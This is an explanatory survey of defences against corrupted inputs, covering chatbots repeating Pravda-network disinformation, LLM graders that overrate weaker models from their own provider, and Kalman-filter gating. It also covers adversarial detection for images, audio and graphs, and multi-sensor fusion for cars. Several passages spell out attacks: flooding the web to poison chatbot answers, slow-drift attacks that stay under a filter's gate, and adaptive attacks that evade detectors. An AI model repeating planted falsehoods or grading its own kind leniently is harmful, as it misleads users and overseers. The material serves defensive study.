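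Voting can't correct a mistake that every model makes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the test set MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models got wrong. Sometimes, though, an answer is marked wrong because the answer key is faulty. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and for six of them the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Faults in the key inflate the measured correlation, though the paper says that the key is right in most cases.

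Correlated errors also weaken checks in which one model grades another, because the grader marks as correct the mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider. They also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers' rankings had been independent.

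### How often chatbots repeat the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network's volume influences chatbots. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a rate of 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They attribute the few failures to data voids rather than to successful "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models repeat them.

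| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each with neutral, leading and malicious wording | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers repeating a claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ much less on links than on repeated claims. This suggests that the chatbots found the network's pages at fairly similar rates in both audits, and that most of the difference is in what the chatbots did with those pages.

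Wording could account for much of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes a ban that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, records no links to Pravda sites in the answers. If the chatbots had failed on only 5% of NewsGuard's neutral prompts, they would have had to fail on about 48% of the other two kinds to produce its overall rate, which is plausible. But when NewsGuard asked plainly whether Azov fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated that false claim.

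The counting rules matter less, at least for answers that cite the network. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links in the smaller audit, four used them to support a false claim. Counting the other 30 as failures would raise the overall failure rate from 5% to only about 12%. Answers that repeated a false claim with a caveat and no Pravda link could raise it further.

The choice of chatbots probably matters too. Gemini alone produced about two thirds of the failures that Alyukov and colleagues found. They didn't test Inflection's or Perplexity's chatbots, which had the highest rates of false claims in a broader NewsGuard audit that August, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). They also ran their audit almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results, and reused five of NewsGuard's claims. By then, companies could have fixed their chatbots' answers about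 those claims, and the coverage could have filled some of the voids.

Both samples are smaller than they look. Alyukov and colleagues asked each chatbot each question eight times, which shows how much its answers vary but not how it would handle a different false claim. For that purpose, the two audits contain 13 and 15 examples, and the smaller one is described as preliminary.

NewsGuard's later figures don't form a clear trend, because the rules and topics changed:

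- NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24% for Pravda claims in May 2025. This includes answers in which the chatbot failed to respond. By that rule, the March rate would have been 52%, so the chatbots seem to have improved, unless the May claims were easier.
- NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives 35% for August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, but covers false news claims in general. Chatbots had also stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they did answer, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%.
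- In January 2026, chatbots repeated Pravda claims in half of cases, as Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reports, but that test used only five claims.

The evidence for data voids is fairly good. All 34 Pravda links in the smaller audit appeared in answers to narrow questions, and none in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Pplware describes a test in which Microsoft's Copilot correctly rejected a rumour about a Danish student's death when asked in English and French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. Alyukov and colleagues asked only in English, so their 5% may be too low for languages with less fact-checking.

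GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked at topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. This is compatible with the 5%, because GDI chose topics where it expected the models to fail and also counted contested claims.

Data voids and deliberate flooding can occur together. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas the Pravda network republishes pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But a network that translates everything into dozens of languages will fill many voids without targeting them.

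Counting the 150 sites as one source would stop them from outvoting a few honest pages, but in a data void the network's single vote would still decide the outcome. So a system also needs to require a minimum number of independent sources before it accepts a claim, or check the claim against other evidence.

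## Using neighbouring information to test a suspicious input

Even when there are few independent sources, a system can often predict what an input should be from what lies next to it. A thermometer should read about the same as it did a minute ago, and about the same as another one across the room. A stop sign usually stands at a junction, and a handwritten 7 looks like other handwritten 7s. A check of this kind has four steps:

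1. Predict the input from its neighbours in time, in space, in a network or among similar past cases.
2. Measure how far the input is from the prediction.
3. Compare that distance with the distances that clean inputs normally produce.
4. Keep the input if the distance is normal. Otherwise, reduce its weight or replace it with the prediction.

Testing an input against its neighbours works only if the neighbours are harder to corrupt than the input. If an attacker can set both, the value predicted from the neighbours will match the corrupted value.

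### The gate in a tracking filter

A Kalman filter, which engineers use to track aircraft and vehicles, alternates between predicting the next value and correcting that prediction with a new reading. Tracking systems usually test the reading with a *gate* before using it. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) describes this gate in detail.

Suppose the filter predicts a temperature $\hat{x}$ with error variance $P$, and the sensor reports $z$ with noise variance $R$. The difference $z - \hat{x}$, called the residual, contains both errors. They are independent, so their variances add up to $S = P + R$. The gate divides the squared residual by this expected variance:

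$$d^2 = \frac{(z-\hat{x})^2}{S}.$$

If the errors are normally distributed and nothing is wrong, $d^2$ averages 1. A normally distributed error stays within 2.576 standard deviations 99% of the time, and 2.576² is 6.63, so a gate that rejects scores above 6.63 will reject 1% of the good readings. For a position with two coordinates, the 99% limit is 9.21.

Let $P$ and $R$ both be 0.02, so that $S$ is 0.04, and let the prediction be 20.0 degrees. A reading of 21.0 scores 1/0.04 = 25, so the filter rejects it and keeps its prediction. A reading of 20.4 scores 0.16/0.04 = 4 and passes. The filter then moves its estimate towards the reading by a fraction of the gap between them. This fraction, called the gain, is $P/(P+R)$, or 0.5 here, so the new estimate is 20.2.

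A gate can make estimates less accurate even when nothing goes wrong. In a simulation by Or of a moving object, the filter's assumptions were all correct, but a 95% gate raised the typical position error from about 3.3 to 5.4 (with a margin of about 1.1) because the filter sometimes discarded valid readings.

Gating can also bias a filter that learns the sensor's noise level from accepted readings. The gate removes the largest residuals, so the sensor looks more precise than it is. The filter then lowers its noise estimate, which narrows the gate and rejects more good readings. In Or's simulation, the estimated noise variance ended at 0.797 times the true value, and the filter rejected 9% of readings instead of the intended 5%. Comparing the scores with the average expected after gating, instead of the usual average, brought the estimate to 1.04 times the true value.

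*Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), a design for locating moving devices by radio, combines a 99% gate with noise estimates that it rescales when the average score drifts. If that average covers only accepted readings, it will have the bias that Or describes. An attacker could also push the average the other way by sending readings that always score just under the limit. The higher average would make the filter assume more noise and widen its gate.

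### Slow drift

A more basic weakness of the gate is that its prediction comes from the same sensor's earlier readings, so an attacker who controls the thermometer controls both the reading and the prediction it is checked against. Suppose the attacker always reports 0.4 degrees above the filter's prediction. Each reading scores 4 and passes, and with a gain of 0.5 it moves the estimate by 0.2. The next prediction is 20.2, so the attacker reports 20.6, and so on. After 50 readings, the estimate is 10 degrees too high and the gate has not rejected anything.

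Summing the residuals helps because honest ones partly cancel. The sum of $n$ honest residuals has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{n}$, whereas the attacker's sum is $0.4n$. After four readings, the attacker's sum is 1.6, which is four standard deviations from zero. A 99% limit on the sum of 50 residuals would be 3.64, which would limit the attacker to about 1.8 degrees of drift instead of 10.

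But the attacker can use up the same allowance again in the next 50 readings. Stopping the drift altogether requires a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a second thermometer, whose readings will differ more and more from the drifting estimate. A later section covers drift attacks on vehicles that combine several sensors to find their position.

### Real changes that look like errors

The filter can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true reading because it is surprising. Say a heater comes on and the room really does jump to 21.0 degrees. The filter rejects the first reading, as before, and its uncertainty grows because it has made no correction. If it assumes that the temperature's change between readings has a variance of 0.01, $S$ rises to 0.05, then 0.06, and so on. The true temperature's score falls below 6.63 only after 12 rejections.

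The filter can limit a reading's influence instead of rejecting it, as the Huber estimator does. If the filter caps the residual at 1.345 standard deviations, or 0.27 degrees, no reading can move the estimate by more than 0.13 degrees.

| | Reject scores above 6.63 | Cap the residual at 0.27 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effect of one reading of 100 degrees | 0 | 0.13 degrees |
| Largest drift an attacker can cause in 50 readings | 12.9 degrees | 6.7 degrees |
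| Readings needed to get within 0.2 degrees after a real jump of 1 degree | 13 | 6 |

In this example, the cap handles slow drift better and follows real changes sooner, but each wild reading adds a small error. The cap seems the better choice unless wild readings are common and all in the same direction.

### Objects in a scene

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers built neighbour checks for neural networks. Models and attacks have changed since then, so the results are more useful for showing how each check fails than for predicting its success rate today.

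In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether the objects in a picture belong together. Stickers on a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign, but a zebra crossing next to it still suggests a stop sign. The researchers started with an object detector that proposes regions of the picture and then labels each one. They trained a second network to describe how each region relates to the other regions and to the whole scene.

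For each kind of object, they then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, on descriptions of clean examples. An autoencoder for speed limit signs reconstructs the surroundings of a real one well but those of a stop sign badly. If the detector labels a region "speed limit" and the reconstruction error is high, the system flags it.

Across six kinds of attack and two datasets, the check had an AUROC between 0.869 and 0.989 (0.5 is chance). Most of this performance came from the appearance of the region itself, since a version without the explicit relations between regions scored between 0.810 and 0.976. The relations mattered more when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the full check caught 54% of 1,000 altered stop signs, and the reduced version caught 33%.

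A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is still too high for the system to trust every alarm. If one sign in 10,000 is altered, and each sign counts as one region, the check raises about ten false alarms per 10,000 signs and catches the altered sign about half the time, so only about one alarm in twenty is real. After an alarm, it would be sensible to slow down and look again, but not to replace the label automatically.

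Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker alters only one object. Even then, the corruption can affect the check on other objects. In one picture, the detector mislabelled an altered horse, and the check flagged both the horse and the unaltered person, though the researchers say this was rare. The attacker in their tests knew the detector but did not also try to fool the check. *ADC* (2021) later presented attacks that target object detectors and are designed to evade context checks.

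### The first half of a recording

An attacker can add faint noise to a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes it as a sentence of the attacker's choice. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes a check that needs no retraining. The system transcribes the first half of the recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript.

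For an ordinary recording about rats saying goodbye, the two transcriptions differed by one letter ("raps" instead of "rats"). The recogniser transcribed an altered recording as a request to cancel a medical appointment, but it transcribed the first half alone as "he goes cancer". The noise had its intended effect only when the recogniser processed the whole recording.

The check had AUROCs of 0.930 and 0.936 on two speech datasets of 50 to 100 recordings each. A year later, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) described it as the only method designed specifically to detect adversarial audio.

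Yang and colleagues also tested attacks on their own check. Altering only the first half worked on 2% of recordings, and altering the halves separately and joining them failed. But an attacker who knew where the system would cut the recording could design noise that worked on both the whole recording and its first half, which lowered the AUROC to 0.607.

Moving the cut to two thirds of the way through restored it to 0.957. A cut at a random point gave 0.889, but this fell to 0.785 when the attacker had prepared for three different cuts. So the paper's claim that the check resists adaptive attacks (attacks designed with knowledge of the defence) holds mainly when the defender picks the cut at random after the attacker has finished.

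The check also depends on the noise working only on the recording as a whole. An attack that distorts every moment in the same way might cause the same errors in both transcripts, which would then agree and pass the check.

### Nearest training examples

A neighbour can also be a similar case from the past. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compare an input with training examples at every layer of a neural network. The layers transform an image step by step, so an altered 7 that the network reads as a 3 may still look like a 7 in the early layers. Their method works as follows:

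1. Record each layer's output for every training example.
2. For a new input, find the 75 training examples with the most similar output at each layer.
3. For each possible label, count how many of these neighbours, over all layers, have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for a few hundred held-out examples under their true labels. The share of held-out examples with a count at least as high is the *credibility* of the label.
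5. Return the label with the highest credibility, and treat the answer as suspicious if even that is low.

Suppose a network has four layers, so there are 300 neighbours, and 60 of them are not 7s. If 30 of 750 held-out examples have 60 or more mismatches, the label "7" has a credibility of 4%.

The method barely changed clean accuracy. Under attack, its accuracy depended heavily on the attack:

| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | With neighbours |
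|---|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Basic iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Carlini–Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Basic iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Carlini–Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Basic iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network, so the altered image stays close to its original class in most layers. Papernot and McDaniel suspect that the basic iterative attack adds real features of the wrong class. Many of the wrong answers had low credibility, so a system could still avoid acting on them by abstaining.

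The researchers also tried an attack on the method itself, which changes an image until its first-layer output matches that of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of the handwritten digits and 70.0% of the house numbers. They argue that many of the successful images had become ambiguous to people too. That is some reassurance for digits, but a check that this attack defeats on 70% of house numbers needs to be combined with other defences.

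### Neighbours in a network

Graph neural networks classify an item partly by the items it is linked to. In a citation network, the model represents each paper by combining its features with those of linked papers, usually by averaging or summing them. Someone who adds false links therefore adds corrupted inputs to the average or sum.

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, replace the average with a rule called the Soft Medoid. It gives neighbour $i$, with features $x_i$, the weight

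$$w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_q\rVert\right)},$$

so neighbours close to the others count most. The setting $T$, called the temperature, controls how sharply the weight falls. A very high $T$ gives the ordinary mean, and a $T$ near zero selects the single most central neighbour. For the readings 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 100 with $T = 1$, the total distances of the four good readings are between 80.3 and 80.7, and that of the bad one is 319.8. The bad reading gets practically no weight, and the result is 20.06.

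To see when this fails, suppose $b$ of $n$ neighbours are bad and sit together at a distance $p$ from the good ones, which are all identical. Each bad neighbour has a total distance of $(n-b)p$ and each good one has $bp$, so the weight of a bad neighbour relative to a good one is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(n-2b)\,p}{T}\right).$$

If the bad neighbours are a minority, their weight shrinks much faster than $p$ grows, so they lose all influence as they move away. If they are a majority, the good neighbours lose their weight instead. The breakdown point is therefore one half for any $T$.

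Geisler and colleagues tested the rule on Cora ML, a network of machine learning papers. They calculated the share of papers that the model classified correctly and would provably still classify the same way after one added link, after two, and so on. The robustness score was the sum of these shares. A standard model scored 0.21 with a clean accuracy of 82.3%. The most robust version of the new model scored 0.66 with an accuracy of 77.0%, while a milder setting scored 0.52 and was no less accurate than the standard model.

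These certificates come from a vote over many randomly altered copies of the network. The protection is still small in absolute terms. Even in the most robust version, the model's correct answers were certified against an average of only 0.89 added links, up from 0.25.

Papers with few links remain hard to protect. If a paper has two honest neighbours, the rule combines three inputs, including the paper itself, so three false links would make up half of the total. The new models therefore also connect each paper to its neighbours' neighbours. This improved robustness for poorly connected papers by up to eight times, but helped little without the Soft Medoid. Models that resisted false links better could also be less robust to changes in the papers' own features.

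### Covering part of a picture

A printed sticker, or *patch*, can make an image classifier give the wrong answer even when it covers only a small part of the image. A defender who knew where the patch was could cover it and classify the rest of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) shows how to do this when the location is unknown.

The system first prepares a set of masks such that at least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever it is. As *PatchCURE* (2023) explains, if the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide and masks start every $s$ pixels, each mask must be at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide. For a picture 224 pixels wide and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the area, masks of 64 by 64 pixels starting every 33 pixels are enough. Six positions in each direction make 36 masks. The system then works in two rounds:

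1. Classify the picture 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If all the two-mask answers match that mask's original answer, return it. Otherwise, discard it.
3. If no such answer survives, return the most common answer.

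The second round matters because an attacker can design the patch so that the model gives the same wrong answer for most masked pictures, and that answer would win a simple vote.

The certificate rests on one condition, that the classifier gives the correct label for the clean picture under every pair of masks. Now add a patch anywhere. Some mask $m$ covers it completely, and the picture under $m$ is then identical to the clean picture under $m$. So $m$ gives the correct answer, with or without a second mask. There are three cases:

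- All 36 answers agree. They must be correct, because $m$ is one of them.
- They disagree and the most common answer is correct. Every wrong answer fails the second round, because adding $m$ to its mask hides the patch and changes the answer to the correct one. The system falls back on the most common answer.
- They disagree and the most common answer is wrong. Any other wrong answer fails as before, while $m$ gives the correct answer with every second mask, so the system returns that.

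No patch within the assumed size can therefore change the result, even if the attacker knows the whole procedure. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, Xiang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83.9%, compared with about 55% at best for earlier certified defences. They certified the correct answer for 62.1% of test pictures against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, placed anywhere. The 62.1% is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, as *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes, because some pictures without a certificate may also be classified correctly under attack.

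Checking the condition requires the true label, so the certificate applies to a labelled test set and can't be used to confirm that the answer for a new picture is right. It also covers only the patches that the designer planned for. A larger patch would need larger masks, which hide more of the object, and a second patch would need a different set of masks. The method in the example needs at least 36 classifications per picture instead of one.

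PatchCleanser has lasted better than many defences of its time. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls it the best certified defence for single-label images, and extends it to images with several labels.

### Neighbours that share the corruption

Patch masking has a certificate because the attacker controls only one part of the picture. Other neighbours may share the input's fault, like the thermometers in the same draught. An attacker who adds 75 mislabelled near-copies of a picture to the training data could supply all of its nearest neighbours at every layer. A later section covers how to limit the influence of planted training examples.

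Comparing an input with more than one kind of neighbour narrows down what has happened. For a thermometer with several others in the same room, the results would look like this:

| What happens | Compared with its own past | Compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer breaks suddenly | Fails | Fails |
| An attacker slowly shifts one thermometer | Passes | Fails in the end |
| The heater comes on | Fails | Passes |
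| An attacker suddenly shifts all of them | Fails | Passes |
| An attacker slowly shifts all of them | Passes | Passes |

A system that rejects a thermometer's reading only when it disagrees with the other thermometers will catch a single fault and still accept the readings when a heater warms every thermometer. But a sudden attack on every thermometer gives the same test results as the heater, so no threshold can separate the two. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the group, such as the heater's electricity use.

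## Training multi-sensor models so that one sensor can fail

A driverless car can compare sensors that fail for different reasons. Darkness ruins a camera image but doesn't affect LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. A *fusion model* combines such inputs in one network. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the model will use one sensor to make up for the failure of the other.

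### A feature that both sensors measure

In their simplest example, the correct output is

$$y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3.$$

Only sensor 1 measures $z_1$, only sensor 2 measures $z_2$, and both measure $z_3$. For a camera and a LiDAR scanner, $z_1$ might be colour, $z_2$ exact distance and $z_3$ whether an object is present. The model gives weight $g_1$ to sensor 1's copy of $z_3$ and weight $g_2$ to sensor 2's copy. On clean data the two copies are identical, so the output is perfect whenever $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$. Training therefore fixes the sum of the two weights but not how the model splits it between the sensors.

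Suppose the private weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are 1, the shared weight is 10, and the model assigns 1 of the shared weight to sensor 1 and 9 to sensor 2. An error of one unit in every component of sensor 1 shifts the output by 1 + 1 = 2. The same error in sensor 2 shifts it by 1 + 9 = 10. With an even split, the shift is 6 for either sensor. Testing on clean data doesn't reveal these differences because all of these models are equally accurate on it.

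A standard least-squares solver gives the even split, but a neural network may not. The even split also isn't always best. Suppose the private weights are 1 for sensor 1 and 7 for sensor 2, and independent random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to every component of one sensor. The expected squared error is then $\sigma^2(\beta_i^2 + g_i^2)$. With an even split, this is $26\sigma^2$ if sensor 1 is noisy and $74\sigma^2$ if sensor 2 is. With shared weights of 7.4 and 2.6, it is about $56\sigma^2$ in both cases. Taking most of the shared feature from sensor 1 helps because the output already depends heavily on sensor 2's private feature.

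### Training on the worst single fault

Kim and Ghosh turn this into a loss for any fusion model $f$ with inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{max}} = \max_i \; \mathcal{L}\big(y,\, f(x_1, \ldots, x_i + \epsilon_i, \ldots, x_n)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss and $\epsilon_i$ is noise added to source $i$ alone. The training loop works as follows:

1. Take a batch of examples and make one copy of it per sensor, with noise in that sensor only.
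2. Run the model on every copy and calculate the losses.
3. Update the parameters using only the copy with the largest loss.
4. Take a new batch, leave it clean and update the parameters on that.
5. Repeat from step 1.

A faster version skips the comparison and corrupts the sensors in turn.

Kim and Ghosh tested this on AVOD, a car detector that combines a camera with LiDAR, using the KITTI driving dataset. The noise was severe, with a standard deviation of 191 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The scores below are average precision for 3D detection of cars of moderate difficulty. This measure penalises both missed cars and false detections, and its maximum is 100.

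| Noise during training | Clean | Worse sensor noisy | Other sensor noisy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 72.7 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| Both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 | 65.4 |
| One sensor, worst case | 67.1 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| One sensor, in turn | 67.6 | 57.6 | 66.3 |

Without robust training, noise in one sensor can lower the detector's score by as much as 31 points. Adding noise to both sensors during training recovers about a third of that loss, and training on the worst single fault recovers about two thirds.

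The training lowers precision on clean inputs by 5.6 points, almost entirely on cars of moderate difficulty. The scores for easy and hard cars each drop by less than half a point. By average precision alone, the training would be worthwhile only if the worse sensor were this noisy more than about a fifth of the time. For a detector used in a car, it seems right to give the bad cases more weight than that, because missing half the traffic is dangerous even if it happens only in rare conditions.

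These results probably overstate the protection against unfamiliar faults, because training and testing used the same kind of noise. A second experiment used a more realistic fault, keeping only 16 of the LiDAR's 64 lasers or a quarter of the rows in the camera image. Worst-case training raised the lower score from 51.7 to 57.9, a smaller gain than in the first experiment.

### Changing how the features mix

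The fusion step also affects how well a model tolerates a failed sensor. A network represents each input as a stack of *channels*, grids of numbers that each record where some pattern appears. AVOD's standard fusion step averages the first camera channel with the first LiDAR channel, the second with the second, and so on. Every output channel is half camera and half LiDAR, so noise in either sensor affects all of them.

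Kim and Ghosh's alternative, the latent ensemble layer, stacks all the channels from both sensors. Each output channel is a weighted sum over the whole stack, with negative values set to zero. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them towards zero, so each output channel draws on only a few inputs. Some output channels can then depend on one sensor alone, so a fault in the other does not affect them.

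With no noise in training, this layer raised the score under the worse fault from 41.8 to 54.0 but lowered the clean score from 72.7 to 67.7. Adding worst-case training raised that faulty score to 60.4, slightly below the 62.1 that the same training achieved with plain averaging. The layer and the training seem to fix much the same weakness, so a designer may need only one of them.

Neither experiment involved an attacker, but in an appendix Kim and Ghosh analyse one who picks the worst error up to a fixed size. They conclude that if the private weights are fairly balanced, training against attacks on both sensors at once protects just as well against an attack on one, but I would not rely on this.

 

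In the example with weights of 1, 1 and 10, an attack on both sensors shifts the output by 12 however the model splits the 10. Training against that attack therefore does not favor a split of 5 and 5 over one of 1 and 9. With the 1 and 9 split, an attack on one sensor can still shift the output by 10.

### Removing a whole sensor during training

*Modality dropout* removes whole inputs during training instead of adding noise to them (a modality is one kind of input, such as images or text). *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026), a study of engine diagnosis in heavy vehicles, used it because a plain fusion model didn't consistently beat a model that used text alone. The plain model had learned to rely on its strongest input and treat the others as noise. In each training batch, the study set each of the three inputs to zero with probability 0.2 but always kept at least one, so about half of all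 batches were missing an input.

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) credits sensor dropout to Neverova and colleagues (2016) and notes that its benefit varies a lot between architectures and datasets. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) tested it on an event detector with eight sensors. With all sensors working, the detector's AUC (where 0.5 is chance) was 1.000 with or without dropout training. The benefit was large when four sensors were lost, with an AUC of 0.741 after ordinary training and 0.982 after dropout training. With seven sensors lost, dropout training raised the AUC only from 0.543 to 0.586.

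As that paper's title suggests, a model that tolerates missing sensors may not tolerate noisy ones. In the linear example, if we leave out the private features, keep the shared weight of 10, and train equally often with both sensors, only the first, and only the second, the squared error is smallest when each sensor has a weight of about 6.7. These weights are a compromise that makes the output a third too high when both sensors work and a third too low when one is missing. Dropout balances the sensors but, in this model, makes the output more sensitive to a wrong reading, because a unit error in one sensor shifts the output by 6.7, compared with 5 for an even split without dropout. A neural network can avoid the compromise by recognising an input of all zeros, but a corrupted sensor rarely sends zeros.

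*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares fusion models on nuScenes-R, a driving benchmark with simulated sensor failures. It scores them by mean average precision (mAP) over ten kinds of object.

| Model | Clean | All LiDAR data removed | All camera images blank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 67.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
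| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |

BEVFusion-PKU detects nothing without LiDAR, even though its cameras still work and a camera-only detector in the same comparison scores 34.9. CMT and MoME, which were trained with sensor dropout, score higher than the camera-only detector when LiDAR is missing. The models also differ in other ways, so dropout may not explain the whole gap.

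### Gates that weight sensors by apparent quality

Some fusion models include a *gate*, a small network that decides how much each sensor should count for the current scene. A typical gate gives each sensor a score $s_i$ and combines the features $F_i$ as

$$F = \sum_i w_i F_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The gate's weighting resembles the inverse-variance weights for thermometers, except that the gate estimates reliability again for each input. ReliFusion, described in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025), uses learned reliability scores this way to balance LiDAR and camera data.

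Park and colleagues' model, MoME, has three decoders, one for camera features, one for LiDAR features and one for both. A router sends each candidate object to only one of them. The researchers first trained the decoders on complete data. They then froze the decoders and trained the router, removing the LiDAR a third of the time and the cameras a third of the time. They trained it to choose the camera decoder when the LiDAR was missing, the LiDAR decoder when the cameras were missing, and the joint decoder otherwise.

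The router learned this task well. It sent 92% of candidates to the camera decoder when the LiDAR was missing, and all of them to the LiDAR decoder when the cameras were. Its choices also changed when part of a sensor's view was cut off or blocked. With the LiDAR limited to a third of its usual field of view, the router sent 62% of candidates to the camera decoder, compared with 6% in clean conditions. With simulated mud on the camera images, it sent 15% to the LiDAR decoder, compared with none in clean conditions. Bad weather barely changed its choices, which is unsurprising because its training simulated only missing sensors. The share that went to the joint decoder was 99% in fog, 95% in snow and 94% in sun glare, compared with 94% in clean conditions.

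A gate can also give more weight to the corrupted sensor, because it estimates each sensor's quality from that sensor's own data. Suppose a car is 20 metres away on a dark night. The camera image is grainy but gives the right distance, while a corrupted LiDAR returns a crisp outline at 30 metres. If the gate scores the camera 0 and the LiDAR 3, a softmax gives the LiDAR 95% of the weight. Applying these weights directly to the distances gives 29.5 metres, compared with 25 for a plain average. Capping each weight at 60% would limit the result to 26 metres.

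Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) may have found a case of this in *Repair Before You Fuse*. They ran MoME on data with LiDAR crosstalk, which is interference between scanners that adds false points. It scored 10.8 mAP, compared with 42.4 when they removed the LiDAR data altogether, so the corrupted data was worse than none. They don't report which decoders the router chose, so the gate is only a likely cause. Three other fusion models in the same table lost less than two points to crosstalk, though their figures average over several severities and MoME's covers only one.

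Gates don't reliably help with missing inputs either. *MuteBench* (2026) tested six fusion architectures on nine datasets, mostly medical recordings and wearable-sensor data. Models that route inputs between specialised subnetworks lost the most accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons. But architecture type explained only a small part of the variation between models, so this isn't a strong reason to reject gates.

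*SARFusion* (2026) estimates reliability for the whole scene as well as for each object, because fog affects everything while an obstruction may affect only one car. It also criticises earlier methods for concentrating on faults chosen in advance. The scene-level estimate should help with weather, but if it comes from the same camera and LiDAR, anyone who corrupts one of them can still influence it.

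### Where current models stand

The newest results differ widely by kind of fault. Thai and colleagues tested the detector Focals Conv-F on KITTI-C, which adds 20 kinds of corruption to KITTI at five severities. They then inserted small correction modules just before the step that combines the sensors, and trained only those modules. The table also includes published scores for RoboFusion-L, a separately trained model designed for robustness.

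| Condition | Focals Conv-F | With correction modules | RoboFusion-L |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 85.9 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 | 85.3 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 | 85.5 |
| Moving objects | 28.2 | 29.2 | 49.3 |
| Random noise in LiDAR | 81.5 | 82.5 | 76.6 |
| Average of 20 corruptions | 73.7 | 77.0 | 81.7 |

Focals Conv-F looks fairly robust on average, but its precision falls by more than half in snow. RoboFusion-L does far better in bad weather but worse with LiDAR noise. Anyone choosing between such models therefore needs the score for each fault, starting with the worst faults the vehicle is likely to meet.

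The correction modules are attractive because they leave the original detector unchanged and barely reduce performance on clean data in these tests. However, they can only improve evidence that is still present. On nuScenes-R, adding them to MoME changed its score without LiDAR from 42.4 to 42.1. Their training also used artificial corruptions, so the gains may be smaller for damage that looks different.

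*MambaFusion* (2026), which uses modality dropout with a probability of 0.15, reports an average of 68.5 mAP on the corruptions in nuScenes-C, about 91% of its 74.9 mAP on clean data. Like the scores above, this average measures resistance to faults that the benchmark's designers simulated, not to an attacker who searches for the model's weak points.

### Attacks through the camera alone

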